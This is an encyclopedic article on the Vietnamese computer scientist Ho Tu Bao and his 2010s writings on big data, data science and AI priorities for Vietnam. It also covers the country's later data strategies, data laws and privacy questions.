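# Ho Tu Bao on big data and data science for Vietnam in the 2010s

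## Ho Tu Bao and Vietnam's interest in data in the 2010s

Ho Tu Bao (Hồ Tú Bảo) is a Vietnamese computer scientist who specializes in machine learning, the study of how computers can find patterns in data and apply them to new cases. He taught in Japan from 1993 to 2018, then took charge of the Data Science Lab at the Vietnam Institute for Advanced Study in Mathematics (VIASM), a state research institute in Hanoi. During the 2010s he explained big data (data sets too large or complex for ordinary information technology) and data science (the science of creating, managing, analysing and using data) to Vietnamese audiences. He argued that the country needed usable databases and people able to work with them.

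By then, officials, journalists and scientists in Vietnam were talking a great deal about digital technology, usually under the name "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Only a few slide decks, an essay and some shorter items remain from Ho's part in that discussion, and several are undated.

### Career

Ho graduated in applied mathematics from Hanoi University of Technology in 1978 and became a researcher at the Institute of Information Technology in Hanoi the next year. According to the page *Tu Bao Ho* on the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) website, he then took a master's degree (1984) and a doctorate (1987) in computer science at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris. He did his doctoral work at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. In 1998 he received his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, from Paris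 Dauphine University.

Ho's early work in Vietnam was on expert systems, programs meant to reason like a specialist in a narrow field. The government's science-information service lists him in VISTA's *Thông tin nhà nghiên cứu KH&CN* as a member of a national project on knowledge representation and expert systems that ran from 1986 to 1990. Some thirty years later, in his essay *AI nào cho Việt Nam?* ("Which AI for Vietnam?"), Ho recalled that Vietnamese AI researchers had once tried and failed to build a system for diagnosing illness. They had hoped to make thousands of copies so that doctors in remote hospitals and health stations could treat patients almost as well as leading specialists. He does not name the project, but the dates fit the national one.

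He arrived at JAIST on 8 July 1993, according to JAIST slides on his years there. The slides also reproduce a greeting in Japanese that calls him the first Vietnamese professor in Japan and expresses the hope that he will be a bridge between the two countries. But in his first six years there were only six Vietnamese at the institute, and it had no joint research with Vietnamese universities. He helped organise a Japan-Vietnam data mining workshop in Hanoi in 2004 and the 2008 Hanoi meeting of PRICAI, an Asia-Pacific conference on artificial intelligence.

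Two short biographies, Goethe-Institut's *Professor Dr. Ho Tu Bao* and VNU International School's *Prof. DSc. Ho Tu Bao*, describe him as a professor and laboratory head at JAIST from 1993 to 2018. The more exact JAIST page lists him as a visiting associate professor until 1997 and a professor in the School of Knowledge Science from 1998.

Ho Tu Bao was researching big data before it became a public topic. Between 2013 and 2017 he led two projects on shrinking very large data sets to a form that a computer can analyse, funded by the Asian Office of Aerospace Research and Development, an arm of the US Air Force. VISTA also lists a project for Fujitsu's Hokuriku company on predicting failures in IT systems (2014 to 2015), and one for Vietnam National University in Ho Chi Minh City on learning from electronic medical records (2015 to 2017). The medical work is the most relevant to what he later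 told Vietnamese readers, because patient records became one of his standard examples.

In 2018 he became professor emeritus at JAIST, director of the VIASM lab and scientific director of the John von Neumann Institute, which belongs to Vietnam National University in Ho Chi Minh City.

### What machine learning is

Ho attributes the need for machine learning to the failure of expert systems. His essay describes the old approach to artificial intelligence as inference plus knowledge, in which an "inference engine" applies rules of logic to a store of knowledge. Somebody had to write that knowledge down in explicit form, and experts can do this for only part of what they know. The rest is tacit knowledge, the experience and intuition that people use but cannot readily state as rules. A doctor's tacit knowledge does, however, leave traces in the records of what the doctor observed and prescribed,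 and Ho presents machine learning as a way to recover it from those records.

An earlier lecture by Ho, *Về khoa học dữ liệu và khai phá dữ liệu* ("On data science and data mining"), gives a small example of how a machine does this. It uses eight cells, four healthy and four cancerous. Each is light or dark and has one or two nuclei and one or two tails. A learning program receives descriptions of all eight, labelled healthy or cancerous, and searches for a rule that separates the two groups, for instance that a dark cell with two nuclei is cancerous. It can then apply the rule to an undiagnosed cell.

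In general, the program receives pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x describes an object and each y is its label, and searches for a function f such that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. A function that fits eight known cells may still mislabel the ninth, so the researcher holds back some labelled cases and tests the finished function on them.

Supervised learning uses labelled data. Without labels, the program can only group similar things together, which is unsupervised learning. Ho illustrates this with faces of apsaras, the celestial dancers of Khmer temple carving, described by 127 measured points and grouped by shape. An ethnologist then has to check whether the groups mean anything.

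Ho borrows a formal definition of learning from the American computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who wrote in 1997 that a program learns from experience E, for a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T, as measured by P, improves with E. The definition does not require the program to give reasons for its results. In the cell example, T is telling the two kinds of cell apart, E is the labelled cells, and P could be the share of new cells the program classifies correctly.

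That last point somewhat complicates Ho's claim in the essay that machine learning turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The claim holds well for a rule about dark cells with two nuclei, which a doctor can read and dispute, but poorly for neural networks, which store what they have learned as a large set of numbers. Ho's lecture slides include a comparison of methods, taken from a website, in which the neural network model is "essentially unreadable". A hospital could use such a model to apply its doctors' knowledge without anyone being able to state that knowledge.

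### The Fourth Industrial Revolution in Vietnam

The Fourth Industrial Revolution is so named because it follows three earlier ones, based in turn on steam power, electricity, and computers and automation. Germany's government had promoted a related idea, "Industry 4.0", since about 2011, and the World Economic Forum popularised the newer name in January 2016. The phrase entered official use in Vietnam on 4 May 2017, when the prime minister, Nguyễn Xuân Phúc, issued Directive 16/CT-TTg on strengthening the country's capacity to take part in the Fourth Industrial Revolution. He told ministries to develop digital infrastructure, support start-ups and shift teaching towards science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

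In Vietnamese, the term could refer to almost any production changed by digital technologies. Ho's *AI nào cho Việt Nam?* used it more narrowly, for a change driven by cloud computing, the internet of things, big data and artificial intelligence, which had all made breakthroughs in the same few years and were reinforcing one another. The main feature of this change was "smart production", which people expected to depend mostly on AI. Ho wrote that the country had already spent more than a year describing the revolution and that it was time to decide what to do and how.

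He was not alone in this. According to VIASM's *Annual Report 2017* (2018), the institute held a panel in August 2017 on "the 3.141592654…th industrial revolution". The speakers included the mathematician Ngô Bảo Châu and Trương Gia Bình, the founder of the technology company FPT. The title was presumably a mathematicians' joke about the overused slogan "fourth industrial revolution".

Interest in data itself went beyond slogans. One of Ho's slides reproduces a press headline of 7 July 2015 about the "huge" demand for big data staff. In May 2017, VIASM's one-week short course "Introduction to Data Science" drew 262 people in Hanoi and 400 in Ho Chi Minh City. That was more than a third of the total attendances at VIASM's conferences, schools and short courses that year, which it put at a little over 1,700. A course on applied statistics two months later had 90 participants. These figures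 do not show who came or what they learned, but demand went well beyond the usual audience of a mathematics institute whose seminar rooms held 70.

### Ho's public role before 2018

Ho was by then also a familiar commentator on the quality of Vietnamese universities and research. In an article for the newspaper *Tiền Phong*, *Về đội ngũ giáo sư của đại học chất lượng cao* ("On the professors of a high-quality university"), he argued that Vietnam could find good students and afford good buildings. Some people had calculated that a first-rate university would cost as much as one Boeing, and Ho replied that a little less waste or corruption would more than cover the cost. He thought professors active in international research were scarce, and he wanted to recruit them from the best people at home, Vietnamese scholars abroad and outstanding young graduates of foreign universities. Ho, who was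 himself one of the scholars abroad, thought the chance to bring them back would soon pass because they were probably the last generation abroad with both good Vietnamese and a strong attachment to the country.

The article has no date, but two related items do. In *Góp ý sau khi đọc bài "Đánh giá nghiên cứu cơ bản"* ("Comments on 'Evaluating basic research'"), a response to a piece of 4 May 2007 in the magazine *Tia Sáng*, he agreed that international publication should be the main test of basic research. In a 2007 talk in Hanoi, he said that Vietnam's 5,259 professors and associate professors had produced about 2,400 papers in international journals between 1995 and 2004, or roughly half a paper each in ten years.

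These interventions were not about big data, but they help explain the later ones. Ho was used to speaking publicly about what Vietnam lacked, and he tended to say it was trained people. He was also in a position to act, as one of two vice-chairs of VIASM's scientific council, under Châu, for the 2014 to 2017 term. By the end of 2017, VIASM was preparing a data science research programme headed by Ho.

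### The surviving texts and their dates

Most of what is known of Ho's views on data comes from two texts. The first is an undated slide deck in English called "Data Science Overview". The known copy is a repost, and no original has turned up on a site belonging to Ho or to VIASM. Ho mentions the prime minister's directive of 4 May 2017 in the deck, so he finished it on or after that day. The deck also lists three other lecturers, Phùng Quốc Định of Deakin University, Nguyễn Xuân Long of the University of Michigan and Bùi Hải Hưng of Adobe Research. All three taught with him on VIASM's short course of 15 to 21 May 2017, so he very probably made the slides for that course.

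The second is *AI nào cho Việt Nam?*, an essay for general readers. Ho argues that Vietnam should put AI built on its own data, in fields such as farming, tourism and health, ahead of robots. He mentions a speech by the French president on 29 March 2018 and the robot Sophia's appearance in Hanoi on "13 July just past", which dates the essay to the second half of 2018. He signed it from the John von Neumann Institute and VIASM. He calls it an article, which suggests that he wrote it for a newspaper or magazine, though which one is not known.

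Two other decks date from before and after these. The earlier one, the lecture with the eight cells, has the English title "Data mining landscape". A talk by Ho with that title is first in the list of foundation topics in VNU-UET's *Trường hè Khai phá Dữ liệu* (2016), the programme of a data mining summer school at the University of Engineering and Technology in Hanoi. On several slides Ho refers students to other lecturers for details, and those names and topics match the programme closely enough to treat the lecture as one given there. The later deck, *10 points to AI in Vietnam* (2018), is in English and is on the website of Quang Trung Software City, a technology park in Ho Chi Minh City. Its date comes only from the file's URL.

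| Text or talk | Date | Venue and audience |
|---|---|---|
| "Big Data and Service Science", chapter with three co-authors | 2013 | Academic book on service innovation |
| Interview | 2015 | Bulletin of Vietnam National University |
| "Science and Technology Innovation is the key for Vietnam's Development" | Volume 32, probably 2016 | *VNU Journal of Science* |
| "Data mining landscape" | 16 August 2016 (inferred) | Summer school in Hanoi; students |
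| "Data Science Overview" | May 2017 (inferred) | VIASM short course, Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City |
| *AI nào cho Việt Nam?* | After 13 July 2018 | First place of publication unknown; general readers |
| *10 points to AI in Vietnam* | About 31 October 2018 | Event and audience unknown |

The list is probably incomplete. Ho's JAIST page links to "some Vietnamese writings", but the known items in that folder are about universities and research, and no other 2010s article by him on data has turned up there or in *Tia Sáng*. There are no recordings or transcripts of the talks, only slides, and a slide often consists of a heading and a diagram that Ho would have explained aloud.

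## How Ho defines big data and data science

Ho gave his Vietnamese audiences three definitions of big data. All three appear on one slide in *Khoa học phân tích dữ liệu lớn và Học máy thống kê* (2015), a deck about analysing big data with statistical methods of machine learning, and he reused the slide in his lecture the following year. His main definition, "View 1", is data sets too large or complex for traditional information technology to handle. View 2 is that big data is a set of technologies, including both tools and processes. View 3 is that it is an objective phenomenon that companies and other organisations must face to develop.

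### Testing the three views on a hospital

A provincial hospital might have written records on 100,000 patients. Ho's slides put a book at one megabyte, so even if each patient's file were as long as a book, the archive would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. That is too small to meet View 1's size criterion, but the archive may still meet the complexity criterion, because the files mix laboratory values, prescriptions and doctors' notes, written at different times by people with different habits.

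On View 2, the hospital is doing big data if it spreads its files over many machines and processes them in parallel, however few patients it has. On View 3, its records count as soon as it has to decide what to do with them, as nearly every hospital does. View 3 is closer to a call to action than a definition. Only View 1 describes the data themselves, although its threshold moves as ordinary tools improve.

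Ho treats complexity as more important than size. One of his slides, headed "Big data can be very small", uses an example from MIKE2.0, an open guide to information management. An aircraft with 100,000 sensors, each producing eight bytes a second, generates 100,000 × 3,600 × 8 bytes in an hour of flight, or just under three gigabytes. That much data is easy to store, but it is hard to work out what the readings mean in combination.

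A second example comes from his own research. Webspam, a collection of 350,000 documents, takes up only 23.3 gigabytes, but each document has about 16.6 million variables. Ho and his colleague Khoat Than represented the documents as mixtures of 2,000 topics, where a topic is a set of probabilities for words that tend to occur together. This reduced the collection to 33.2 megabytes. A program classified the reduced documents correctly 99.146% of the time, compared with the best known result of 99.15% on the originals.

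Complexity also underlies Ho's statement in his 2016 lecture that about 80% of data is unstructured (emails, photos, web pages) and only 5–10% fits the rows and columns of a database. In an older deck, *Giới thiệu về quản lý tri thức* ("Introduction to knowledge management"), he credits the 80% to the software company Oracle. An entry on unstructured data at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, quotes a 1998 statement by the bank Merrill Lynch that "some estimates run as high as 80%", and adds that the number's origin is unclear. In *Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend*, John Mancini recalls tracing it to a 1998 report by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. Nobody produced the report, although he offered a free membership of his trade association to anyone who could.

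Mancini then asked 500 senior executives to guess the unstructured share of data in their own organisations, and the average was 63%. TDWI's *Unstructured Data* (2007) reported an earlier survey that found 31% unstructured, 22% semi-structured and 47% structured, though TDWI conceded that its respondents mostly worked with structured data. Both surveys collected guesses, and only about data inside organisations. The 80% figure is best treated as folklore. Ho's point that much of what organisations keep does not fit a table holds even on TDWI's figures.

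### Data science, statistics and data mining

In *AI nào cho Việt Nam?*, Ho defines data science very broadly, as the science of creating, managing, analysing and using data. On his JAIST page, he describes it more specifically as a field that merges statistics, machine learning and domain knowledge to help people make the right decisions in complex circumstances. By this definition, a hospital's data science project would need doctors as well as analysts.

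Ho seems to have adopted the term "data science" gradually. A diagram in the 2015 deck shows the steps from data sources through storage and analysis to the presentation of results. It is titled "a scheme of big data analysis", and nearly the same diagram appears in the 2016 lecture as "A scheme of data science".

Both decks also compare statistics with data mining, the search for new and useful knowledge in large data sets:

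| | Statistics | Data mining |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Structured, mostly numerical | Unstructured or semi-structured |
| Collection | Researchers set a goal, then gather data for it | The data usually have no connection with the goal |
| Size | Small, usually uniform | Large, usually mixed |
| Reasoning | Deductive, from theory | Inductive, from theory and rules of thumb |
| Kind of analysis | Confirms | Explores |
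| Probability distribution | Assumes one | Assumes none |

Data science in Ho's sense covers both statistics and data mining, along with building and maintaining the database. A statistician testing whether a drug lowers blood pressure recruits patients, gives half of them the drug at random and compares the two groups. A data miner takes ten years of prescriptions, written to treat patients, and looks for patterns nobody had asked about. The table separates the two fields too sharply, because in the same decks Ho lists exploratory data analysis, which uses data to suggest hypotheses, among the methods of statistics.

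Ho thinks the boundaries between machine learning and statistics are fading. In his account, machine learning began with symbols and rules of thumb, and its researchers only later based their algorithms on statistical models. Statisticians had developed many of their methods for small data sets before computers existed, and were slow to adapt. According to the essay, the two fields have moved closer together over the past twenty years or so, and their combination produced data science.

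The lasso, a method Ho covers at some length in 2015, shows what he means. Ordinary linear regression predicts a quantity y from p measurements,

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ,

and chooses the weights β that make the squared errors as small as possible. The lasso adds a limit, |β₁| + … + |βₚ| ≤ t. When t is small, many weights become exactly zero and the model drops those measurements, which makes it easier to read and less likely to fit accidents in the data. Ho reproduces figures from a 2014 keynote by Yoram Singer on Google's systems, which apply penalties of this kind to regression. One problem had 868 million raw features, of which 20 million (2.3%) kept a non-zero weight. Regression is a very old statistical technique, but running it at that scale took computer science.

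### Is data science part of AI?

Ho writes in the essay that one can regard data science as part of AI "in the broad sense", because most branches of AI, including image recognition, translation and speech recognition, now advance by applying machine learning to data.

Machine learning can also be seen as one part of data science. A 2017 data science course at the Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST) covers it alongside data cleaning, integration and visualisation. On that view, a data scientist uses AI only when a problem calls for it. Ho's diagram fits this better than his sentence does, since it shows machine learning as one box in the analysis layer, next to statistics and data mining.

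Data science and AI overlap, mostly in machine learning, but neither fully contains the other. A hospital that merges duplicate patient files or counts its empty beds is doing data science by Ho's definition, though few people would call that AI. A chess program that searches through possible moves is AI, but it need not learn from any data. Ho's qualifier "in the broad sense" suggests that he was not insisting on a strict hierarchy. He was writing for readers who associated AI with robots and wanted to show them how much of it depended on data.

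### The argument from tacit knowledge

His deeper reason for linking the two is that machine learning, he argues, can use records of what experts did to recover the tacit knowledge they could not write down as rules for an expert system. Ho took the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge from Ikujiro Nonaka, the founding head of the JAIST school where he taught. His slides on knowledge management present Nonaka's theory that people learn tacit knowledge from one another through long and close contact, as apprentices do, and make it explicit by putting their experience into words. In the essay, machine learning makes this knowledge explicit, so experts no longer have to put it into words themselves.

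Ho gives the example of the Vietnamese system for diagnosing illness, which its makers hoped to copy for remote clinics. Many others shared that hope, and in 1985 UNESCO and the World Health Organization helped sponsor a meeting on medical expert systems for developing countries. Vasko and Menta Lecheta (1986) edited its papers as *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Medical Expert Systems*. Ho writes that expert systems failed everywhere, not only in Vietnam, mainly because experts' knowledge was hard to make explicit. He had called this the constant bottleneck of AI in an earlier history of the field, *Trí tuệ nhân tạo và chặng đường 50 năm* ("Artificial intelligence and its 50-year journey").

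Papers from the time give a more mixed picture. In *OREST*, Hồ, Phạm and colleagues (1989) described a general tool for building expert systems that let an expert enter knowledge as objects and if-then rules. In *Hệ trợ giúp kê và kiểm tra đơn thuốc chữa bệnh* (1995), Nguyễn recalls that the Institute of Information Technology had been experimenting since the late 1980s with systems for internal medicine, acupuncture and traditional medicine. He adds that OREST was meant to generate such systems. His own program used 234 rules to write and check prescriptions for high blood pressure. One rule recommends a diuretic for a patient who has persistent high blood pressure, cannot take beta blockers and has never had treatment. Nguyễn reports that the reasoning mechanism ran well in tests, but he gives no results from patients.

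"Failed everywhere" is too strong. Expert systems suit narrow problems for which doctors already have written guidance, and Truong, Ha and colleagues (2024) were still building one for traditional Vietnamese medicine, partly because experienced practitioners were scarce. Ho's explanation fits general diagnosis much better. He was also working on machine learning while he was still building the kind of expert system it would replace, whereas his essay presents it as a remedy that came later. In 1989, OREST already had two learning modules, one of which, CABRO, derived rules from observed examples.

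The argument is weakest where it moves from records to knowledge. A prescription shows what a doctor did, and the doctor may have been wrong. If doctors in a district routinely give antibiotics for colds, a program trained on their prescriptions will learn to do the same. Records also leave out patients who never reached a clinic. Ho knew of the general problem and warned in his 2015 deck that data from many sources, gathered at different times by different techniques, will be inconsistent and biased. He later worked on a version of it. According to VNU's *Professor, D.Sc. Ho Tu Bao*, he co-wrote a 2020 paper on judging whether a drug caused a bad reaction when the patient was taking several drugs at once. A simple count in such records can make a harmless drug look responsible if doctors often prescribe it alongside a harmful one.

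Learning does not always make the knowledge explicit either. In his lecture's comparison of methods, Ho describes neural networks as unreadable and complex decision trees as hard to interpret. The argument supports the more modest conclusion that a machine can use records to reproduce some expert behaviour, good and bad, that nobody could have written out as rules.

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and AlphaGo Zero never played him, though Ho writes that the two Google programs beat Lee in late 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo suits Ho's argument well because it learned partly from records of games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero is a poor example because it used no human games and learned by playing against itself. A hospital cannot learn that way, since it cannot try out millions of treatments to see which ones work.

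### Five steps and eight cells

Ho's 2016 lecture divides data analysis into five steps:

1. Understand the field, collect data and define the problem.
2. Preprocess the data.
3. Extract patterns or models.
4. Interpret and evaluate what the analysis has found.
5. Put the results to practical use.

Only the third step is machine learning. Ho says the early work takes "maybe 70–90% of effort and cost", and the HUST course has the same range, though neither gives a source. Preprocessing includes cleaning the data, combining sources, reducing the number of records or variables, and turning continuous measurements into categories. In a hospital, this could mean finding that two departments record weight in different units or that one patient has three files.

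The eight cells from the same lecture show how the third step works. Ho's 2015 deck gives the features and label of each one:

| Nuclei and tails | Light cell | Dark cell |
|---|---|---|
| One nucleus, one tail | Healthy (H1) | Healthy (H2) |
| One nucleus, two tails | Healthy (H3) | Cancerous (C1) |
| Two nuclei, one tail | Healthy (H4) | Cancerous (C2) |
| Two nuclei, two tails | Cancerous (C3) | Cancerous (C4) |

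A decision tree sorts the cells by testing one feature at a time. Ho's tree tests the number of nuclei first and then colour. A light cell with one nucleus is healthy, and a dark cell with two nuclei is cancerous. The other four cells also need a test for tails, and are healthy if they have one tail and cancerous if they have two. As the table shows, the tree amounts to a single rule: a cell is cancerous if it has at least two of the three signs (dark colour, two nuclei, two tails). Starting with colour or tails would have worked just as well, because the three signs count equally in the rule.

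The tree classifies all eight cells correctly, but that is weak evidence that it has learned anything general. Three features with two values each allow only eight combinations, and the table contains all of them. The fourth step, evaluation, requires cells the program has not seen. Suppose it never sees C1. The three remaining cells with one nucleus are all healthy, so a program that chooses the cleanest split will split on the number of nuclei first and label every cell with one nucleus healthy. It will then misclassify C1, which is cancerous. If each cell is left out in turn, the program gets six of the eight wrong, all except H1 and C4.

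Ho describes the whole process as interactive and iterative. A hospital that got this result would have to go back to the first step and collect more cells before using the program on patients.

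## Why Ho says Vietnam needs data infrastructure

Ho begins his 2018 essay *AI nào cho Việt Nam?* by asking why Vietnam should use AI when many of its industries are still at the level of earlier industrial revolutions. Many governments already had AI strategies, including those of Kenya and Tunisia as well as the United States and Japan. France had set aside €1.5 billion over five years and put the mathematician Cédric Villani in charge. Ho thinks Vietnam needs a strategy too, but wants it to decide first which kinds of AI it needs most.

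### The argument

His answer rests on four premises:

1. Recent breakthroughs in AI come mainly from machine learning.
2. Machine learning works by analysing data.
3. The sectors Vietnam most wants to develop, such as farming, tourism, transport, finance and health, have a great deal of data.
4. Robots and self-driving cars matter greatly to industrial countries but are less urgent for Vietnam, which has not made industry the centre of its development.

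Ho concludes that Vietnam should favour AI built on economic and social data. This requires national, local and company databases and the ability to use them, which he calls the essential digital infrastructure of AI for Vietnam.

Ho made the point about robots to challenge a popular image of AI. He reports that people working in AI were unimpressed by the robot Sophia's show in Hanoi. They thought its facial expressions were quite good, but its greetings and answers used simple, ready-made techniques suited to advertising. He took self-driving cars more seriously, as the product of decades of robot football contests and of races held since 2004 by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

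Ho gives four examples of AI uses he would prioritise. Ministries and provinces could organise their documents so that officials can quickly find everything relevant to an important decision or extract particular clauses. Farm planners could estimate supply and demand for each product, at home and abroad. The state could detect irregular spending and misuse of public property as they happen. Small and medium-sized firms could analyse their business before deciding what to produce. He gives no costs or expected benefits for any of these, so the essay is more convincing about where Vietnam could apply AI than about whether the money would be well spent.

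### Watermelons, pork and a price forecast

In his earlier "Data Science Overview" deck, Ho used the 2017 fall in watermelon and pork prices as an example. Pig farmers had enlarged their herds while Chinese traders were buying heavily, and when the traders bought less, the farmers already had the extra pigs. In the essay he cites a Vietnamese saying that a good harvest brings a bad price, and a good price comes with a bad harvest. Ho wanted "smart farming" to include helping farmers decide how much to produce, while most people interested in it were thinking only of smart farms.

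A simple example, which is not Ho's, shows what a forecast could do. Suppose that the price of a crop is 20 minus total output, and that growers produce an amount equal to last season's price. Then

price this season = 20 − price last season.

The balanced price is 10, because growers who expect 10 produce 10, and buyers then pay 10. But if the price starts at 14, growers produce 14 and the price drops to 6. They then cut output to 6, and the price returns to 14. Economists call this a cobweb, after the shape it makes on a graph.

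Now suppose half the growers plan on the balanced price of 10 and the rest still follow last season's price. The rule becomes

price this season = 15 − ½ × price last season,

and the distance from 10 halves every season.

| How growers plan | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 | Season 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow last season's price | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Half follow last season's price, half plan on 10 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |
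| All trust a forecast of 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Growers who never see the forecast also get steadier prices. But a bad forecast that everyone trusts does more harm than no forecast, because the glut returns every season. Only a forecast of 10 comes true when everybody believes it. To find that number, a forecaster has to know how buyers respond to price and how growers respond to forecasts.

In practice, Ho argues, this requires data on sales, herds and planted areas. In 2017, however, the demand for pork itself changed, and Vietnamese databases cannot show what Chinese buyers will do next year. An agency that counted pigs accurately and published the totals might achieve much of the benefit with ordinary statistics rather than machine learning, so the pork case supports Ho's call for databases more strongly than his call for AI.

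### Data that exist but nobody can use

Ho's premise that the priority sectors have plenty of data is probably true, but much of it is hard to use. In *Crucial role of Data Exchange*, Ngo and Thuy Dieu interviewed Vu Ngoc Son of the National Cybersecurity Association shortly before Vietnam's new data law took effect in July 2025. He said that Vietnam has enough data for AI, but that it is scattered across ministries, sectors and provinces, and that many companies cannot fully use the data they hold. Nguyễn and Vũ, in *Dữ liệu và hạ tầng số* ("Data and digital infrastructure"), likewise describe state agencies' databases as fairly rich but facing difficulties.

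Withheld data are a bigger problem for Ho's argument than scattered data, because he already concludes that Vietnam must build databases it can use. In his public spending example, the office that makes an irregular payment may also keep the record of it. A program cannot flag the payment unless the office hands over its accounts, and better software will not make it do so. The best reply on Ho's behalf is that infrastructure includes rules as well as machines, and that the state can require its agencies to share data. The essay does not discuss such rules, but Vietnam has since written many.

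### Vietnam's strategies and data laws

The prime minister issued the national AI strategy, *Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu, phát triển và ứng dụng* (Thủ tướng Chính phủ, 2021), on 26 January 2021. It set a target of 50 open, linked datasets in economic and social fields by 2030. He told the agriculture ministry to gather, standardise and share open farm data, and the science ministry to support AI products based on data and knowledge particular to Vietnam. This is close to what Ho had asked for, but the strategy also includes robots and autonomous vehicles among the technologies to develop. There is no evidence that his essay influenced it.

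A national data strategy followed in February 2024. In its action plan, the information ministry (Bộ Thông tin và Truyền thông, 2024) set a 2025 deadline for every ministry and province to publish good-quality open data. The priority national databases were to be digitised, connected and in use by 2026. Five pilot data exchanges, where organisations can buy and sell data under supervision, were to finish their trials by 2028.

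The National Assembly then passed the Data Law (*Luật Dữ liệu*) on 30 November 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2025. The law defines data as a resource, gives priority to data in economic and social fields, and provides for a National Data Centre with a database that combines those of other state bodies. Agencies may not collect data again if they can get it from a connected database. The Ministry of Public Security leads the state's management of data, apart from military data.

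People outside government have narrower access. Anyone may use open data, but a firm or researcher who wants other data from the combined database must get the centre's consent and pay a fee. The data exchanges may be more useful for small firms. Vu Ngoc Son expected the exchanges to let a firm ask for the portion it needs instead of buying a whole dataset, though they did not yet exist when he said this.

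In October 2025 the government went further with *Quy định về kết nối, chia sẻ dữ liệu bắt buộc* (Chính phủ, 2025), a decree on compulsory data sharing between state and political bodies at every level. In another data strategy, dated 18 July 2026, Thủ tướng Chính phủ (2026) envisages a unified, shared national data system after 2030 and treats skilled people and command of the technology as decisive.

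It is less clear how much sharing has resulted. Nguyễn and Hồ (2026), in *Chính sách công bố và sử dụng dữ liệu mở* ("Policy on publishing and using open data"), found that people still make limited use of the national data portal, although it holds a lot of data. (This Hồ is Hồ Ngọc Trâm, not Ho Tu Bao.) Agencies release many datasets only on special request, or restrict them by internal decision, although a 2020 decree requires open data to be free for anyone to use. Too many bodies also share responsibility for the data. However, Ho Chi Minh City's open transport data attract more than 200,000 visits a month.

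Nguyễn and Hồ worked from laws and published documents, so they cannot say what share of datasets agencies withhold. They submitted the article in July 2025 and revised it that November, which was too early to judge the decree on compulsory data sharing. Their findings suggest that the main obstacle by then was access to data, more than a shortage of data or policies.

Vietnam is also short of computing capacity. *越南人工智能产业报告* (2026), a Chinese report on Vietnam's AI industry, cites the consultancy Oxford Insights' 2025 index of governments' readiness for AI, which ranked Vietnam 45th in the world. Vietnam scored 88.05 for governance and 73.21 for adoption in the public sector, but only 10.66 for computing capacity. Ho's essay mentions cloud computing and storage as part of AI's environment, but names only databases as essential infrastructure.

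### Privacy

Ho wrote nothing about privacy in the essay, although he used electronic medical records to explain what machines can learn from data. This is a gap, because joining databases makes them more useful but also makes a leak or misuse more harmful. According to *Toàn cảnh ứng dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo tại Việt Nam* (2026), a summary of a survey by the Institute of Information Technology at Vietnam National University in Hanoi, 58% of respondents named privacy as a concern about AI, more than any other concern. The sample is probably not typical of the public, since 65% said they were very familiar with AI.

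Ho's own research offers the best reply. VISTA lists five papers he co-wrote between 2010 and 2012 on finding patterns in data held by several parties while protecting privacy. It also lists one from 2020 on secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

In a textbook version, not taken from his papers, three hospitals want to know how many of their patients reacted badly to a drug, but none wants to reveal its count. The first has 12 cases. It adds a secret random number, say 500, and passes 512 to the second hospital, which adds its 7 and passes on 519. The third adds its 5 and returns 524. The first hospital subtracts 500 and announces a total of 24. The other two have seen only disguised figures. The scheme fails if the first and third hospitals share their figures, because 519 − 512 reveals the second's count.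 More elaborate protocols are designed to prevent this.

So Ho knew that analysts can sometimes combine data without pooling them in the open. But such methods do not settle who may collect the data or for what purpose, which the Data Law partly does. To get personal data from the combined database, an outsider needs the consent of both the centre and the person concerned. But the state can demand data from organisations and individuals without that person's consent in four situations: emergencies, threats to national security short of an emergency, disasters, and riots or terrorism. Agencies must destroy the data once they no longer need them for that purpose.

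The National Assembly passed a Personal Data Protection Law on 26 June 2025, according to the preamble to the national digital transformation strategy (Thủ tướng Chính phủ, *Chiến lược quốc gia về chuyển đổi số*, 2026). Even so, Nguyễn and Hồ saw no specific guidance on handling open data that contain personal information, and warned that agencies could breach privacy if they do not anonymise such data properly.

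### Is industry really less important?

Ho's weakest premise is that Vietnam had not made industry the centre of its development. The ruling party had aimed for years to make Vietnam a basically modern industrial country by 2020. In official statistics for 2018, the year of the essay, industry and construction made up about 34% of GDP, and farming, forestry and fishing about 15%. Ho could have pointed out that farming still employed well over a third of the workforce, but farming's importance would not show that industry was unimportant.

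His conclusion does not really need the premise, though. Robots may be a poor investment where labour is cheap, even in a country full of factories. Factories also produce data that can help predict breakdowns or find defects, and Ho had worked on predicting failures in IT systems for Fujitsu. The 2021 strategy gives the industry and agriculture ministries much the same task of gathering and sharing open datasets. Ho could have listed factory data alongside farm data without changing the rest of his argument.

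He also separates robots from data-based AI too sharply. A self-driving car learns to recognise pedestrians from many recorded images, so it too depends on machine learning and data. Vietnam would do better to ask which data it can collect and which problems are worth solving with them.

### What general-purpose models change

Ho wrote before large language models were widely used. These models confirm his premise that AI needs data, but they weaken his argument that Vietnam therefore needs its own databases. In 2018 he said the country needed its own research on understanding Vietnamese, but a model trained mostly on foreign web text can now translate Vietnamese and summarise official documents. Vu Ngoc Son estimated in 2025 that domestic data make up only about 10% of what AI needs and that the rest comes from global knowledge. He did not say how he got the figure, but the general point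 is sound for many language tasks.

Of Ho's four examples, searching government documents has changed the most. It is much easier now that a ministry doesn't have to train a program on thousands of labelled examples, though the ministry still has to digitise the documents and give the model access to them. Farm planning has changed less. A model can't provide the number of pigs farmers are raising this month, however much text it was trained on, unless somebody counts them. The same goes for a province's latest payments or a small firm's sales.

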